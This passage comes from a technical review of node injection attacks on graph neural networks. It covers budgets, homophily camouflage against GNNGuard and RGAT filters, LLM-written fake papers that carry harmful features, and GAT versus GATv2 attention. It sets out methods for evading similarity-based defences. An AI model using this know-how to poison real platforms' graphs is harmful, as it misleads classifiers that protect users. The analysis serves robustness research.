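The eigenvector helps against SGC and GCN but makes little difference against GIN, and random weights do slightly more damage to GraphSAGE than the eigenvector does. On Cora, random weights also beat TDGIA and G2A2C at this budget, which has more to do with the permitted links than with the attacks. PEA's links can be fractions, and its budget limits the sum of their squares. On Cora, a budget equivalent to about 660 ordinary links would instead allow a link of about 0.04 between every injected node and every genuine one. This would make the total link weight more than twenty times as large and tie the average paper more strongly to fake nodes than to its real neighbours. A new account either follows someone or doesn't, so this budget makes sense mainly for graphs whose links have strengths, such as networks of traffic sensors. On three traffic datasets,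 link weights based on nodes' degrees usually did more damage than PEA.

*PEANUT* argues that models are especially exposed when they use the adjacency matrix directly in message passing. In its most dramatic result, the attacker has access to the normalised matrix $\hat{A}$, so the model doesn't rescale the new links. Two injected nodes then cut SGC's accuracy on Cora from 86.9% to 27.7%. The F1 score, which averages performance over the classes, fell to 6.2%, the score a model would get by putting every paper in the same class. When the model did its own rescaling, two nodes had almost no effect. The large drop therefore depends on a software flaw that lets the attacker write to the model's internal input, and an attacker can't get that access by registering accounts.

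The comparison between architectures doesn't establish the claim either, because all four implementations used the adjacency matrix. They differed in how they combined messages. GIN adds them up, while GraphSAGE averages them, which stops extra link weight from increasing the total. GIN's loss on Cora fell to 4.7 points when the researchers made it average its messages, and GraphSAGE's rose to 49.3 when they made it add them up.

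GraphSAGE's resistance also depended on the injected nodes having zero features. When they had random positive features of ordinary overall size instead, GraphSAGE lost 54.5 points on Cora under PEA and 52.5 under random links.

*PEANUT* tested no attention model, so its results can't show whether attention would help resist the attack. A standard GAT uses the adjacency matrix to decide which nodes are neighbours but calculates the weights itself, so a link with weight 0.04 might count as a full link or not at all, depending on the software.

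### Comparing the attacks

| Method | Model output used | Queries | Victim and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2A2C | Class scores | Many in training, total not reported | GCN on Cora, one node and one link per target | Errors rise from 18.4% to 36.3% |
| TIRBA | Class scores | Many in training, total not reported | GCN on Cora, one node and one link per target | Errors rise from 19.8% to 63.8% |
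| QUGIA | Class scores | Repeated, with a limit per injected node | Average of GCN, GAT and APPNP on Cora, 5% extra nodes | Score of 0.815 remains |
| Label-only attack | Labels | About 544 to 823 | GIN on COIL-DEL, 10% to 20% extra nodes per graph | 51.6% to 71.5% of attacks succeed |
| PEA | Class scores for every node | 1 | GCN on Cora, 5% extra nodes with fractional links | Accuracy falls from 87.0% to 48.0% |

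Only the first two rows are directly comparable. The others differ in the victim, the task or the kind of link allowed. Small budgets per target can also add up to a very large total. One node per target means 1,000 fake nodes for 1,000 targets, while 5% of Cora is 135 nodes for the entire graph. The ranking of attacks can depend on whether the budget is set per target or for the whole graph. Against a GCN on Cora, G2A2C beat TDGIA in both studies that gave each target its own node. With 5% extra nodes shared across the graph, G2A2C lost to TDGIA in the tests by Liu and colleagues and in *PEANUT*, although neither comparison used a GCN alone.

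## Can injected nodes be made to look genuine?

Most of the attacks so far limit only the number of injected nodes, their links and the range of their features. Within those limits, the most harmful node often looks nothing like the nodes it links to. That makes it easier to detect, because most graphs show homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Papers mostly cite papers on the same subject, for instance, so a fake paper with nothing in common with its neighbours stands out.

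### Measuring homophily

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, measure homophily from features, since an attacker doesn't know every node's class. The homophily of node $u$ is

$$h_u=\cos(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j\,d_u}}\,X_j,$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$ and $d$ is a node's number of links. The formula adds up the neighbours' features, much as a GCN would, and compares the result with the node's own features. A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions.

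In the worked example with four genuine neighbours, suppose each node now has two features and the model classifies using only the first. The target has features (1, 1), two of its neighbours also have (1, 1), and the other two have (1, 0). The neighbours have nine links each, so they count equally, and the sum of their features points in the direction (4, 2). The target's homophily is $6/(\sqrt{20}\sqrt{2})$, or 0.95.

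The attacker adds a node with features (−3, 0), which is enough to change the target's class. The new node's only neighbour is the target, so its homophily is $-3/(3\sqrt{2})$, or −0.71. It also lowers the target's homophily to −0.39. A defender who removes every link between nodes with similarity below 0.1 would cut this link, and the target would return to class A.

The attacker can use the second feature to get past the filter. A node with features (−3, 4) does the same harm because the GCN ignores the second feature, but its similarity to the target is 0.14, so the filter keeps it. If the second feature were capped at 2, the filter would remove any node whose first feature was below about −1.6, and a value of −1.6 is too weak to change the target's class.

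### Why strong injected nodes stand out

Chen and colleagues prove that an injection attacker can do at least as much damage as a modification attacker, using no more injected nodes than the modification attacker makes changes. They assume a fixed GNN without non-linear steps, a graph without isolated nodes, budgets that are small relative to the graph, and that both attackers make the best possible choices.

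The proof replaces each changed edge with an injected node. If the modification attacker links $u$ to $v$, the injection attacker adds a node $w$ linked to both and gives it a weakened copy of the features of $v$. In a single-layer network, the copy that affects $u$ equally is

$$X_w=\frac{\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v+1}}\,X_v,$$

where $\tilde{d}_v$ is the degree of $v$ with its self-loop, before the attack. If $v$ has nine links, the copy needs only 52% of the original strength. The attacker can then strengthen or change the features to do more harm than the new edge would. The comparison is generous to injection, though, because it counts one injected node as equal to one changed edge, although the node brings two links and features of the attacker's choosing.

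This freedom also makes the injected node detectable. Chen and colleagues show that when the attacker optimises $X_w$ with PGD, the node's similarity to the target never rises from one step to the next. They conclude that a defender who removes links between dissimilar nodes can make injection no more harmful than modification.

This second theorem needs stronger assumptions. The modification attack may only add edges, the injection attack must start from the replacement just described, and the surrogate must be a linear GNN trained on at least one node from every class. The features must also reveal the class exactly. With two classes, every node has features (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The defender must remove every link whose similarity is no higher than the lowest among genuine links.

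The theorem assumes node features that no real citation network has. All nodes in a class would be identical, and every link between two given classes would have the same low similarity. The defender's rule would then remove all links between classes, including any genuine ones. The theorem explains why optimised nodes become conspicuous, but it can't be used to predict how well a filter will work on Cora.

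The proof also assumes that an injected link is unlikely to stay above the similarity threshold, because the attacker could always do more damage by lowering the similarity further. But an attacker who knows about the filter would stop before reaching the threshold to avoid it.

### Filters inside GNNGuard and RGAT

GNNGuard, a defence from 2020, compares the representations of linked nodes and removes links with low similarity. The original software compares every pair of nodes, which takes too long on large graphs, so Chen and colleagues wrote a version that compares only linked nodes. It repeats the comparison at every layer and gives more weight to neighbours that are more similar.

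They also built RGAT (Robust Graph Attention Network), which puts the threshold inside attention, the step that decides each neighbour's weight. RGAT sets the weight of neighbour $j$ for node $i$ to

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{1}[\cos(x_i,x_j)\ge\tau]}{\sum_{k\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\mathbb{1}[\cos(x_i,x_k)\ge\tau]},$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. As published, the formula gives every neighbour that passes the same weight and contains no learned comparison. RGAT also rescales the representations between layers. Its results are therefore evidence about a similarity filter and say little about the attention of an ordinary GAT.

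With a threshold of 0.1, the worked example gives these results for a single layer:

| Injected features | Similarity to the target | GCN predicts | RGAT keeps the link | RGAT predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | −0.71 | Class B | No | Class A |
| (−3, 4) | 0.14 | Class B | Yes | Class A |
| (−6, 8) | 0.14 | Class B | Yes | Class B |

The second node passes the filter but fails to change RGAT's prediction, because equal weights remove the advantage that a GCN gives to a node with few links. Doubling the node's features changes the prediction, and the node still passes the filter because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Only a limit on the size of the features would stop this attack.

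Weighting neighbours by similarity offers limited protection. The efficient GNNGuard formula still gives the camouflaged node about 15% of the total weight, compared with 18% for the most similar neighbours. The (−6, 8) node would narrowly change this model's prediction too.

### Adding homophily to the attack

Chen and colleagues' harmonious adversarial objective rewards the attacker for keeping injected nodes similar to their neighbours. The attacker minimises

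$$L_{\text{atk}}(f_\theta(A',X'))-\lambda\,\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{inj}}}h_u,$$

where $L_{\text{atk}}$ falls as the model makes more mistakes, $V_{\text{inj}}$ is the set of $\rho$ injected nodes, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of camouflage. In the worked example, the second term would push the injected node's second feature upwards while the first term pushed its first feature down. The researchers chose $\lambda$ for each case from values between 0.5 and 8, keeping it low enough not to weaken the attack on the surrogate.

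They designed the attacks on a GCN, without access to the filters, and tested them on models trained on the clean graph. On Cora, the attacker could inject 60 nodes with up to 20 links each, the same budget as in the *Graph Robustness Benchmark*. The next table shows the filters' accuracy under PGD, which optimises only the features and chooses links at random. The last column shows an ordinary neural network that ignores the graph, so the attack can't affect it.

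| Data | Filter | No attack | PGD | PGD with homophily term | Ignoring the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GNNGuard | 83.6% | 83.1% | 44.0% | 61.8% |
| Cora | RGAT | 85.7% | 79.3% | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | GNNGuard | 74.8% | 74.7% | 33.8% | 65.6% |
| Citeseer | RGAT | 74.9% | 69.3% | 69.1% | 65.6% |
| Computers, products bought together | GNNGuard | 91.6% | 84.9% | 54.3% | 84.1% |
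| Computers, products bought together | RGAT | 93.2% | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.1% |

GNNGuard looked almost immune on the two citation networks until the attacks took homophily into account. Over five attacks on Cora, its average accuracy fell from 83.3% without the homophily term to 44.1% with it, and RGAT's fell from 79.6% to 49.6%. An undefended GCN averaged 36.6% or less under the same attacks, with or without the term. Measured against that GCN, the term removed roughly four-fifths of GNNGuard's benefit and two-thirds of RGAT's. With the term included, a model that ignored Cora's graph would have been more accurate than either defense.

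RGAT hardly changed on Citeseer or Computers. On Computers, it had already lost 14 points to the plain attack, which left it below the network that ignores the graph. The injected nodes were probably passing its filter already, so making them more similar didn't help the attacker. On Citeseer, RGAT had a threshold of 0.2, twice the usual value. It also compares the original features, whereas GNNGuard compares the representations at each layer. Either difference could explain why RGAT held up better there. Even so, adding the homophily term to TDGIA lowered RGAT's accuracy from 71.0% to 60.9%.

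Raising the threshold would catch more camouflaged nodes but would also remove more genuine links. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds by testing them on clean data and on data attacked with PGD, and a defender who expected camouflage might choose different ones. One combination of defences they tested, the efficient GNNGuard with added normalisation and adversarial training (training on attacked examples), kept 78.0% accuracy on Cora under the camouflaged PGD attack.

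The choice of links matters more when the attacker tries to preserve homophily. Methods that fix the links before optimising the features rely on making the features as harmful as necessary, but the homophily term limits how harmful they can become. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted TDGIA to skip targets that the surrogate already misclassifies, so that it doesn't reduce homophily by attacking them. With the homophily term, this version lowered RGAT's accuracy on Cora to 42.2%, compared with 57.0% for the original TDGIA.

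Camouflage helps an attacker a lot against a similarity filter, but it may weaken the attack if the attacker wrongly assumes the victim uses one. On Computers, for example, a GCN with normalisation and adversarial training was 55.0% accurate under plain PGD and 63.3% under the camouflaged version. Averaged over 38 models on Cora, the homophily term strengthened PGD by 4.5 points and TDGIA by only 1.6.

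The method also worked on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages where only about a quarter of links join pages of the same class, although Chen and colleagues expected it to suit graphs where linked nodes usually share a class. Adding the homophily term to their adapted TDGIA reduced the best filter's accuracy from 62.0% to 36.9%. On Squirrel, a similar network, the term improved the attack by at most about four points. Linked pages on Chameleon still have fairly similar features, with an average homophily of 0.62, so a filter can use feature similarity even where classes differ.

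### Matching the distribution

The harmonious objective raises the average homophily of the injected nodes but doesn't necessarily make them typical of the graph. A node with a similarity of 0.14 to its neighbours passes a threshold of 0.1 but may still be unusual in a graph where most nodes score 0.6. A group of injected nodes that all score 0.99 might be just as unusual. Chen and colleagues define an unnoticeable attack as one that barely shifts the graph's whole distribution of homophily. They don't enforce this limit directly, but treat getting past the filters as an approximate test of it.

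In 2022, Tao and colleagues, who built G-NIA, addressed distribution matching with CANA, a camouflage framework that can be added to existing attacks. CANA compares the surroundings of injected nodes with those of genuine ones, considering features and links jointly. One network learns to tell the two groups apart, while the attacker trains the injected nodes to fool that network and still mislead the victim model.

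This kind of camouflage can only hide differences in the data that the attacker's own network processes. A platform may also know when an account registered, which device it used and how quickly it made its links, even if the graph doesn't include this information. Matching the distribution of feature vectors also doesn't guarantee that a real object could have those features. If the features come from text, for example, the attacker needs an actual text that produces them.

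### When an injected node needs text

An attacker would need a title and abstract to add a paper to Cora's network. Lei, Hu and colleagues tested three ways of producing such text in *Intruding with Words* (2024), all of them evasion attacks designed without access to the victim model.

ITGIA, an inversion method, optimises a feature vector and then converts it into text using Vec2Text, a published tool that repeatedly corrects a draft until its vector approaches the desired one. Vec2Text works on vectors of ordinary text, but harmful vectors rarely lie close to the vector of any ordinary text. On Cora, the vectors of the finished texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the ones the attacker wanted.

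Adding the harmonious objective raised this similarity to 0.67, because it pulls the vectors towards those of real papers. The objective weakened the attack on vectors but strengthened the attack with text, which, for one way of choosing links, reduced GCN accuracy on Cora to 65.8% with the objective and 71.4% without it. The texts remained incoherent, so a human reader would probably reject them at once.

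VTGIA avoids that problem by having GPT-3.5, a language model, write the papers. VTGIA uses one prompt for text unlike that of the node's neighbours, another for papers on unrelated subjects such as sport or art, and a third for papers that mix several of the graph's categories. The text was readable but did little harm. Papers on unrelated subjects, for example, left the GCN at least 82.3% accurate on Cora.

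WTGIA uses features that record only whether each of 500 common words appears in a text. The attacker starts with no words and uses gradients to add the most harmful ones, up to a limit. A language model then writes a text that contains the chosen words and, ideally, none of the others on the list. Lei and colleagues could block the other words during writing with Llama 3, an open model, but with GPT-3.5 they could only ask for the chosen words. With both models, they sent drafts back for correction when chosen words were missing.

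| Method on Cora | Readable text | GCN accuracy before | GCN accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack that sets vectors directly | No text | 87.2% | 31.1% |
| ITGIA, with the harmonious objective | No | 87.2% | 65.8% |
| VTGIA, best prompt | Yes | 87.2% | 80.8% |
| WTGIA, with Llama 3 | Mostly | 86.5% | 47.8% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the rest, because WTGIA's victim model used word features and the others used vectors from a language model. It still suggests that experiments overstate the danger by a wide margin when they let an attacker set vectors directly.

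Lei and colleagues also show why passing a similarity filter is easy with word features. Suppose the target uses $k$ of the listed words, the injected paper may use $m$, and the filter requires a cosine similarity above $c$. The paper can then contain up to

$$\max\big(\lfloor m-c\sqrt{mk}\rfloor,\,0\big)$$

words that point to other classes. If both papers use 25 listed words and the threshold is 0.1, that number is 22. Sharing just three words with the target is enough.

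Fitting all those words into a believable abstract is harder. As the limit on words rose, the language models used a smaller share of the required words, and the attack grew stronger, then weaker. On Cora and Citeseer, it worked best at about 50 of the 500 words. On PubMed, GPT-3.5 could not write meaningful text with 75 or more words when it also had to stay on topic. Requiring a suitable topic generally weakened the attack.

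The attacker must also guess how the defender turns text into numbers. With WTGIA's injected papers on Cora, a GCN was 48.3% accurate when it used word features, for one way of choosing links, but 78.2% accurate when it used vectors from a language model. ITGIA's injected papers, which were designed for language-model vectors, lowered accuracy to 66.7% with those vectors but only to 84.9% with word features, because most of their odd words weren't on the list of words that those features cover. A defender can exploit this by changing the encoder. A language model that classifies papers directly from their text was also hard to mislead.

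Lyu and colleagues searched for harmful text in a different way in 2025. Their method, ATAG-LLM, scores each candidate text $a$ for a target $o$ by

$$(1-\lambda)\,c(o,a)+\lambda\sum_i w_i\,c(i,a),$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of two texts' vectors and $w_i$ measures how much a nearby node $i$ matters to the prediction. Here $\lambda$ balances the target against its surroundings. A language model writes candidates under three kinds of instruction. One simply asks for a text unlike the target's. Another also supplies existing texts to imitate, and the third asks the model to blend those texts and reuse their keywords. The attack keeps the candidate with the lowest score.

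Although this method seeks out dissimilar text, its instructions limit how far the text can stray by requiring a believable product of the right kind and a normal length. In preliminary tests with random feature vectors, attacks on the efficient GNNGuard became much less effective once similarity fell below a certain level. With texts copied from real products, lower similarity made the attack more successful even against that filter. This is probably because real texts seldom fall below the threshold, since two descriptions of history books, for example, always share some language.

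ATAG-LLM's readable text beat TDGIA's directly chosen features on the fitness products but not on the history books. The fitness titles average 22 words, while the book texts average 228. A short title may be easier to make both natural and misleading, although the two networks also differ in size and in the number of links per product.

### What a similarity test can miss

Injected nodes are easier to disguise in retweet trees, because the attacker can copy real accounts. Foth and colleagues injected copies of real users, so the simple outlier checks that Wang, Dou and colleagues had relied on would find nothing unusual in any one account's features. A homophily filter could remove a copied account only if it differed from the user it was attached to by more than genuine retweeters differ from one another.

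An exact duplicate of another user is suspicious to anyone who searches the whole platform for duplicates. Measuring homophily can't reveal this, because the measure compares a node only with its neighbours. It also can't distinguish a sensible abstract from a list of words with the same vector. Chen and colleagues object similarly to an older test, which checks whether an attack preserves the distribution of links per node. Shuffling the features among the nodes would make the graph meaningless without changing that distribution.

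Low homophily can therefore help identify fake nodes, but normal homophily is only weak evidence that a node is genuine. Researchers who claim their injected nodes are hard to detect should run detectors on them, as Wang, Nie and colleagues did with their injected accounts.

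## How do GAT and GATv2 weigh an injected neighbour?

A GCN weighs each neighbour's message by counting links, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns to calculate the weights from the nodes' features. A GAT can therefore give an injected node little weight, but it can also give that node most of the attention, because the attacker chooses the features that determine its weight. Many people expect attention to make the network more robust. For example, a survey of attention-based GNNs by Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) describes attention as a way to filter out noisy information automatically.

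### From scores to weights

Petar Veličković and colleagues published GAT in 2018. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?*, identified a limitation in its formula and proposed a revised version, GATv2. In both versions, node $i$ gives each neighbour $j$ a score $e_{ij}$. GAT calculates it as

$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[\,W h_i \,\|\, W h_j\,]\big),$$

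where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the nodes' current representations, $W$ is a learned matrix, $a$ is a learned vector, and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, usually 0.2.

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1, and the node's new representation is a weighted sum of its neighbours' messages:

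$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}\exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i'=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}\alpha_{ij}\,W h_j\Big).$$

Most software adds a self-loop, so $N(i)$ includes the node itself. A GAT layer usually runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own $W$ and $a$, and joins their outputs.

In the worked example, the target and its four genuine neighbours each have a value of +1. Suppose these five nodes each have a score of 0 and the injected node has a score of $s$. The injected node then receives $e^s/(5+e^s)$ of the attention, and the prediction changes when its value falls below $-5e^{-s}$.

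| Injected node's score | Share of attention | Number needed to change the class |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | Below −0.25 |
| 0 | 17% | Below −5 |
| −3 | 1% | Below −100 |

The middle row is equal weighting, which matches a GCN that divides by the receiver's degree. With a score of 3, even an ordinary class B node with a number of −1 changes the target's class. With a score of −3, the injected node would need features a hundred times as strong as that ordinary node's to do the same. A GCN with the symmetric rule falls between these cases, with a break-even point of −2.4.

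Having more genuine neighbours still protects the target. With twenty instead of four, an injected node with a score of 3 gets 49% of the attention. The injected node's own number of links doesn't affect its weight in the first layer, because the softmax compares only the target's neighbours. Unlike in a GCN, it can link to twenty targets without losing weight at any of them. Extra links may still weaken it in later layers, since its own representation then includes messages from more genuine nodes.

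### Why GAT's ranking is static

The vector $a$ has one half for the attending node and one for the neighbour. Calling these halves $a_1$ and $a_2$, Brody and colleagues rewrite the score as

$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(t_i+s_j), \qquad t_i=a_1^{\top}W h_i, \qquad s_j=a_2^{\top}W h_j.$$

The score of every neighbour of $i$ includes the same $t_i$, so $t_i$ doesn't affect their order. LeakyReLU and softmax also preserve this order, because both give a larger output for a larger input. The order therefore depends only on $s_j$, which is the same whichever node is attending.

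Brody and colleagues call this static attention, and define a scoring function as static if the same node scores at least as high as every other node, whichever node is attending. With several heads, the top-scoring node can differ between heads, but the ranking within each head is still the same for every attending node.

The attending node can change only how evenly it spreads its attention. Suppose the genuine nodes have $s_j=0$ and the injected node has $s_j=3$. If $t_i=0$, the scores are 0 and 3, and the injected node gets 80% of the attention. If $t_i=-3$, the sums are −3 and 0, LeakyReLU turns them into −0.6 and 0, and the injected node's share falls to 27%. Lowering $t_i$ further doesn't reduce the share, because all the sums are then negative and LeakyReLU shrinks them by the same factor.

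Brody and colleagues designed an artificial task to show what a static ranking can't do. Each node in one group has a letter and a number, and each node in a second group has only a letter. Every node in the second group links to all the nodes in the first and must find the number that goes with its letter, so each needs to attend to a different neighbour. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data, whatever the size of the groups. With eight heads it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both with a single head, even with 100 letters.

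### What a static ranking gives an attacker

The formula implies that if an injected node has a higher $s_j$ than every genuine node, it gets the largest share of attention at every node it links to, although this is an inference and not an experimental result. The largest share is always at least an equal share, which is one sixth when six nodes divide the attention. An attacker could therefore find one feature vector that produces a high $s_j$ and use it against many targets.

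An injected node that ranks first for one target may not rank first for another, because the other target may have a genuine neighbour with a higher $s_j$.

In the first layer, $s_j$ is a weighted sum of the node's features, so a white-box attacker can see from the model's weights which features raise it. If the features are words, the attacker can list the words with the largest positive weights and use the same list for every target, much as AFGSM reuses its list of harmful words.

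The injected node also has to carry a harmful message, which may conflict with attracting attention because both the score and the message depend on $W h_j$. If the words that attract attention also support the target's true class, the attacker has to add enough harmful words to outweigh them. Limits on the features make this harder. With eight heads, the vector may also need to rank highly for several heads at once, but each head's ranking is still the same for every target.

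A static ranking could also help the defender. If a GAT ranked neighbours with a suspicious feature last, it would do so for every node, so a single fake neighbour with that feature would have little influence anywhere. But ordinary training on a clean graph gives the model no particular reason to learn such a ranking, because the graph contains no fake nodes.

### How GATv2 makes the ranking dynamic

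GATv2 applies LeakyReLU before the last weight vector instead of after it:

$$e_{ij}=a^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[\,h_i\,\|\,h_j\,]\big).$$

In GAT, $a$ combines the transformed features of both nodes into a single number, and LeakyReLU acts on that number. In GATv2, $W$ produces several numbers that depend on both nodes, LeakyReLU acts on each one separately, and $a$ then combines the results. Some of the numbers from $W$ may be positive for one attending node and negative for another, so the same neighbour can rank differently for the two nodes.

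A small case makes this concrete. Suppose each node has a single feature, $W$ produces the two numbers $h_i+h_j$ and $-(h_i+h_j)$, and $a$ adds them after LeakyReLU. One of the two is always positive and the other negative, so the score is

$$e_{ij}=|h_i+h_j|-0.2\,|h_i+h_j|=0.8\,|h_i+h_j|.$$

A node with value +1 gives a score of 1.6 to a neighbour with value +1 and 0 to a neighbour with value −1. A node with value −1 gives the reverse scores. Each node therefore gives the higher score to the neighbour that shares its value, which no single GAT head can do for both nodes.

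Brody and colleagues prove that GATv2 can compute dynamic attention. For any choice of one neighbour per node, some set of weights makes every node give its chosen neighbour the highest score. The proof relies on the fact that a neural network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function. It doesn't guarantee that training will find these weights, so a trained GATv2 may still rank neighbours in nearly the same order for every node.

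### Why this doesn't stop a targeted attack

Dynamic attention allows the ranking of neighbours to differ between nodes, but doesn't limit how high an attacker can raise a neighbour's score for one particular node. Once the attacker has chosen a target, $h_i$ is fixed, and the score depends only on the injected features. If the attacker knows the model, they can use gradients to change those features in ways that increase both the attention and the harm the message causes.

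The small GATv2 example already has this weakness. The target and its four genuine neighbours again have value +1, and their scores for each other are 1.6. The sign of the result determines the class.

| Injected node's number | Its score at the target | Share of attention | Result | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 4% | 0.92 | A |
| −3 | 1.6 | 17% | 0.33 | A |
| −5 | 3.2 | 50% | −1.99 | B |

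This GATv2 gives almost no attention weight to an ordinary member of class B, but gives half to an extreme one. Its break-even point is about −3.5, compared with −2.4 for the GCN, so it is harder to attack but far from immune. The node with value −5 would also rank first for a node with value −1, with a score of 4.8. So even if attention is dynamic among ordinary nodes, one extreme node can still rank first for all of them.

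The same can happen in larger GATv2 layers. Each attending node shifts the numbers inside LeakyReLU by a fixed amount, while the injected node's contribution grows with its features. If the score keeps rising as the features grow in some direction, a large enough vector gets the highest score from every target in that layer. Some learned weights avoid this. With a score of $-0.8\,|h_i-h_j|$, for example, an injected number of −3 would get less than 1% of the attention at the target, and more extreme numbers would get even less. GATv2's formula allows such a score but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn one.

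With strict limits on features, the attacker may have to design a different node for each target, so sharing one injected node among many targets should be less effective against GATv2 than against GAT. This would not hinder an attacker who already injects one node per target, as in the tests of G2A2C and TIRBA. Measuring the difference between the two models in practice requires attacks optimised on the attention models themselves.

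### GATv2 with random false links

Brody and colleagues tested how well the models cope with false links, but the links were random. They used two graphs from the Open Graph Benchmark, a public collection of datasets. The ogbn-arxiv graph is a citation network with 169,343 papers and about 1.2 million edges, and ogbn-mag is an academic network with 1.9 million nodes and 21 million edges. For each noise ratio $p$, they added $p$ times as many false edges as there were real ones, between randomly chosen pairs of unlinked nodes. They then trained the models on the noisy graph, with ten runs for each ratio.

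Without false edges, the models were almost equally accurate. With eight heads each, GAT scored 71.5% on ogbn-arxiv and GATv2 scored 71.9%. On ogbn-mag, with one head, they scored 32.2% and 32.6%. As the noise ratio rose towards 0.5, accuracy fell on both graphs, and it fell faster for GAT. Brody and colleagues plotted the noisy results but did not tabulate them. On ogbn-arxiv, the plotted accuracies lie between roughly 66% and 72%, so GATv2's advantage there was at most a few points.

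Brody and colleagues also tested a version of GAT that scores neighbours by a dot product, as transformers do. It can compute dynamic attention in many cases, though not for every set of node representations, and its accuracy also fell more slowly than GAT's. This supports the view that dynamic attention, rather than some other detail of GATv2, was the reason for the difference. They hypothesise that dynamic attention helps a model tell false edges from real ones, but they report only accuracy, not how much attention the false edges received.

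This test doesn't measure resistance to an attacker. The false edges weren't chosen to do harm, and they join genuine nodes with their original features, so the test leaves out the extreme or carefully combined features that make injected nodes dangerous. The noise is also spread over the graph, whereas an attacker would concentrate on the nodes that are easiest to misclassify. At a ratio of 0.5, an average paper in ogbn-arxiv gets about seven false links in addition to its fourteen real ones.

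Dynamic attention is also well suited to handling random edges. A biology paper wrongly linked to a physics paper is a bad neighbour for that paper but a good one for other biology papers. GAT has to rank it the same way for every attending paper, while GATv2 can rank it differently for each. An injected node, however, may be a bad neighbour for every genuine node, in which case a model can ignore it without using a different ranking for each one.

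The test doesn't cover evasion either, because the false edges were present during training and the models could learn weights that partly compensated for them. It is closer to poisoning, except that the false edges were random rather than chosen by an attacker.

Edges chosen by an attacker can do much more damage than random ones. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2020), who developed a more robust version of GAT called RoGAT, tested the original GAT on Cora with Meta-attack, a poisoning attack that changes existing edges. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 75.6% when the attacker changed 10% of the edges, and to 54.8% at 25%. At 25%, the number of links between papers of different classes had more than doubled, while the number within classes had barely changed. GAT had the features of the papers at both ends of each link, but still gave the harmful links too much weight. This was a graph modification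 attack on a different graph, so the size of the drop isn't directly comparable with the random-edge results.

### Rogue nodes in GAT

Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2018), in *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks*, came closer to node injection by giving a few nodes a very large number of false links. They randomly selected papers from the validation set, which they did not use for training labels or for measuring test accuracy. They deleted all of these papers' links and linked each one to random nodes anywhere in the graph. They repeated each test 20 times.

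| Graph | Rogue nodes | Links per rogue node | Total rogue links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 to 60 | 100 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| Citeseer | 40 to 80 | 500 | 20,000 to 40,000 |

On Cora, the largest test added more false links than there were real ones, and five times as many as the *Graph Robustness Benchmark* allows for the same number of injected nodes. Citeseer has fewer than 5,000 real links, and even the smallest test added at least four times as many false ones. The rogue nodes were real papers that kept their own features but lost their real links, so this was strictly random graph modification before training, not node injection.

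Shanthamallu and colleagues conclude that GAT is highly vulnerable to noisy nodes with many links, and attribute this to how it divides its attention. On Cora and Citeseer, GAT weighted the neighbours of most nodes almost equally, especially for nodes with few links, so a rogue node had about as much influence as a genuine neighbour wherever it was linked. With 60 rogue nodes on Cora, an average paper has about two rogue neighbours and four genuine ones. If attention were divided equally among these neighbours and the paper's self-loop, the rogue nodes would receive about 30% of it.

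They measured uniformity by adding up the absolute differences between a node's attention weights and equal weights, then dividing by the node's number of links. This can make the weights at well-connected nodes look more uniform than they are. Two sets of weights that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2 in total, so a node with 100 links can't score above 0.02. Their plots of the weights at individual nodes are better evidence, and also show nearly equal weights in some large neighbourhoods.

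Their version of the attention formula also leaves out LeakyReLU. Without it, $t_i$ appears as the same factor in the top and bottom of the softmax and cancels:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{t_i+s_j}}{\sum_k e^{t_i+s_k}}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The attending node then can't even change how concentrated the attention is. If the software used this formula, the study tested a more restricted form of static attention than the one Brody and colleagues analysed.

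Shanthamallu and colleagues added two penalties to GAT's training, one to limit each node's influence across the graph and one to discourage equal weights. With rogue nodes present, they report better accuracy than the original GAT's. But the penalties as printed can't explain the improvement. The first adds up every attention weight in the graph, but each node's weights always total 1, so the sum never changes. The second counts the weights that aren't zero, and softmax never produces an exact zero. The software may have calculated something different from the published formulas.

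Even when genuine papers receive near-equal attention, an injected node could receive more. Some words in a real paper may raise $s_j$ while others lower it, which would keep most papers' scores close together. An attacker could give a node only words that raise it. The study didn't measure how much attention such a node could attract, because its rogue nodes kept their original words.

### When can attention ignore bad links?

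Theorists have studied this question with artificial graphs in which they control how informative the features and links are. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) describes a simple version with two classes and one feature per node. The feature follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and standard deviation $\sigma$ in both. Two nodes are linked with probability $p$ if they belong to the same class and $q$ if they don't.

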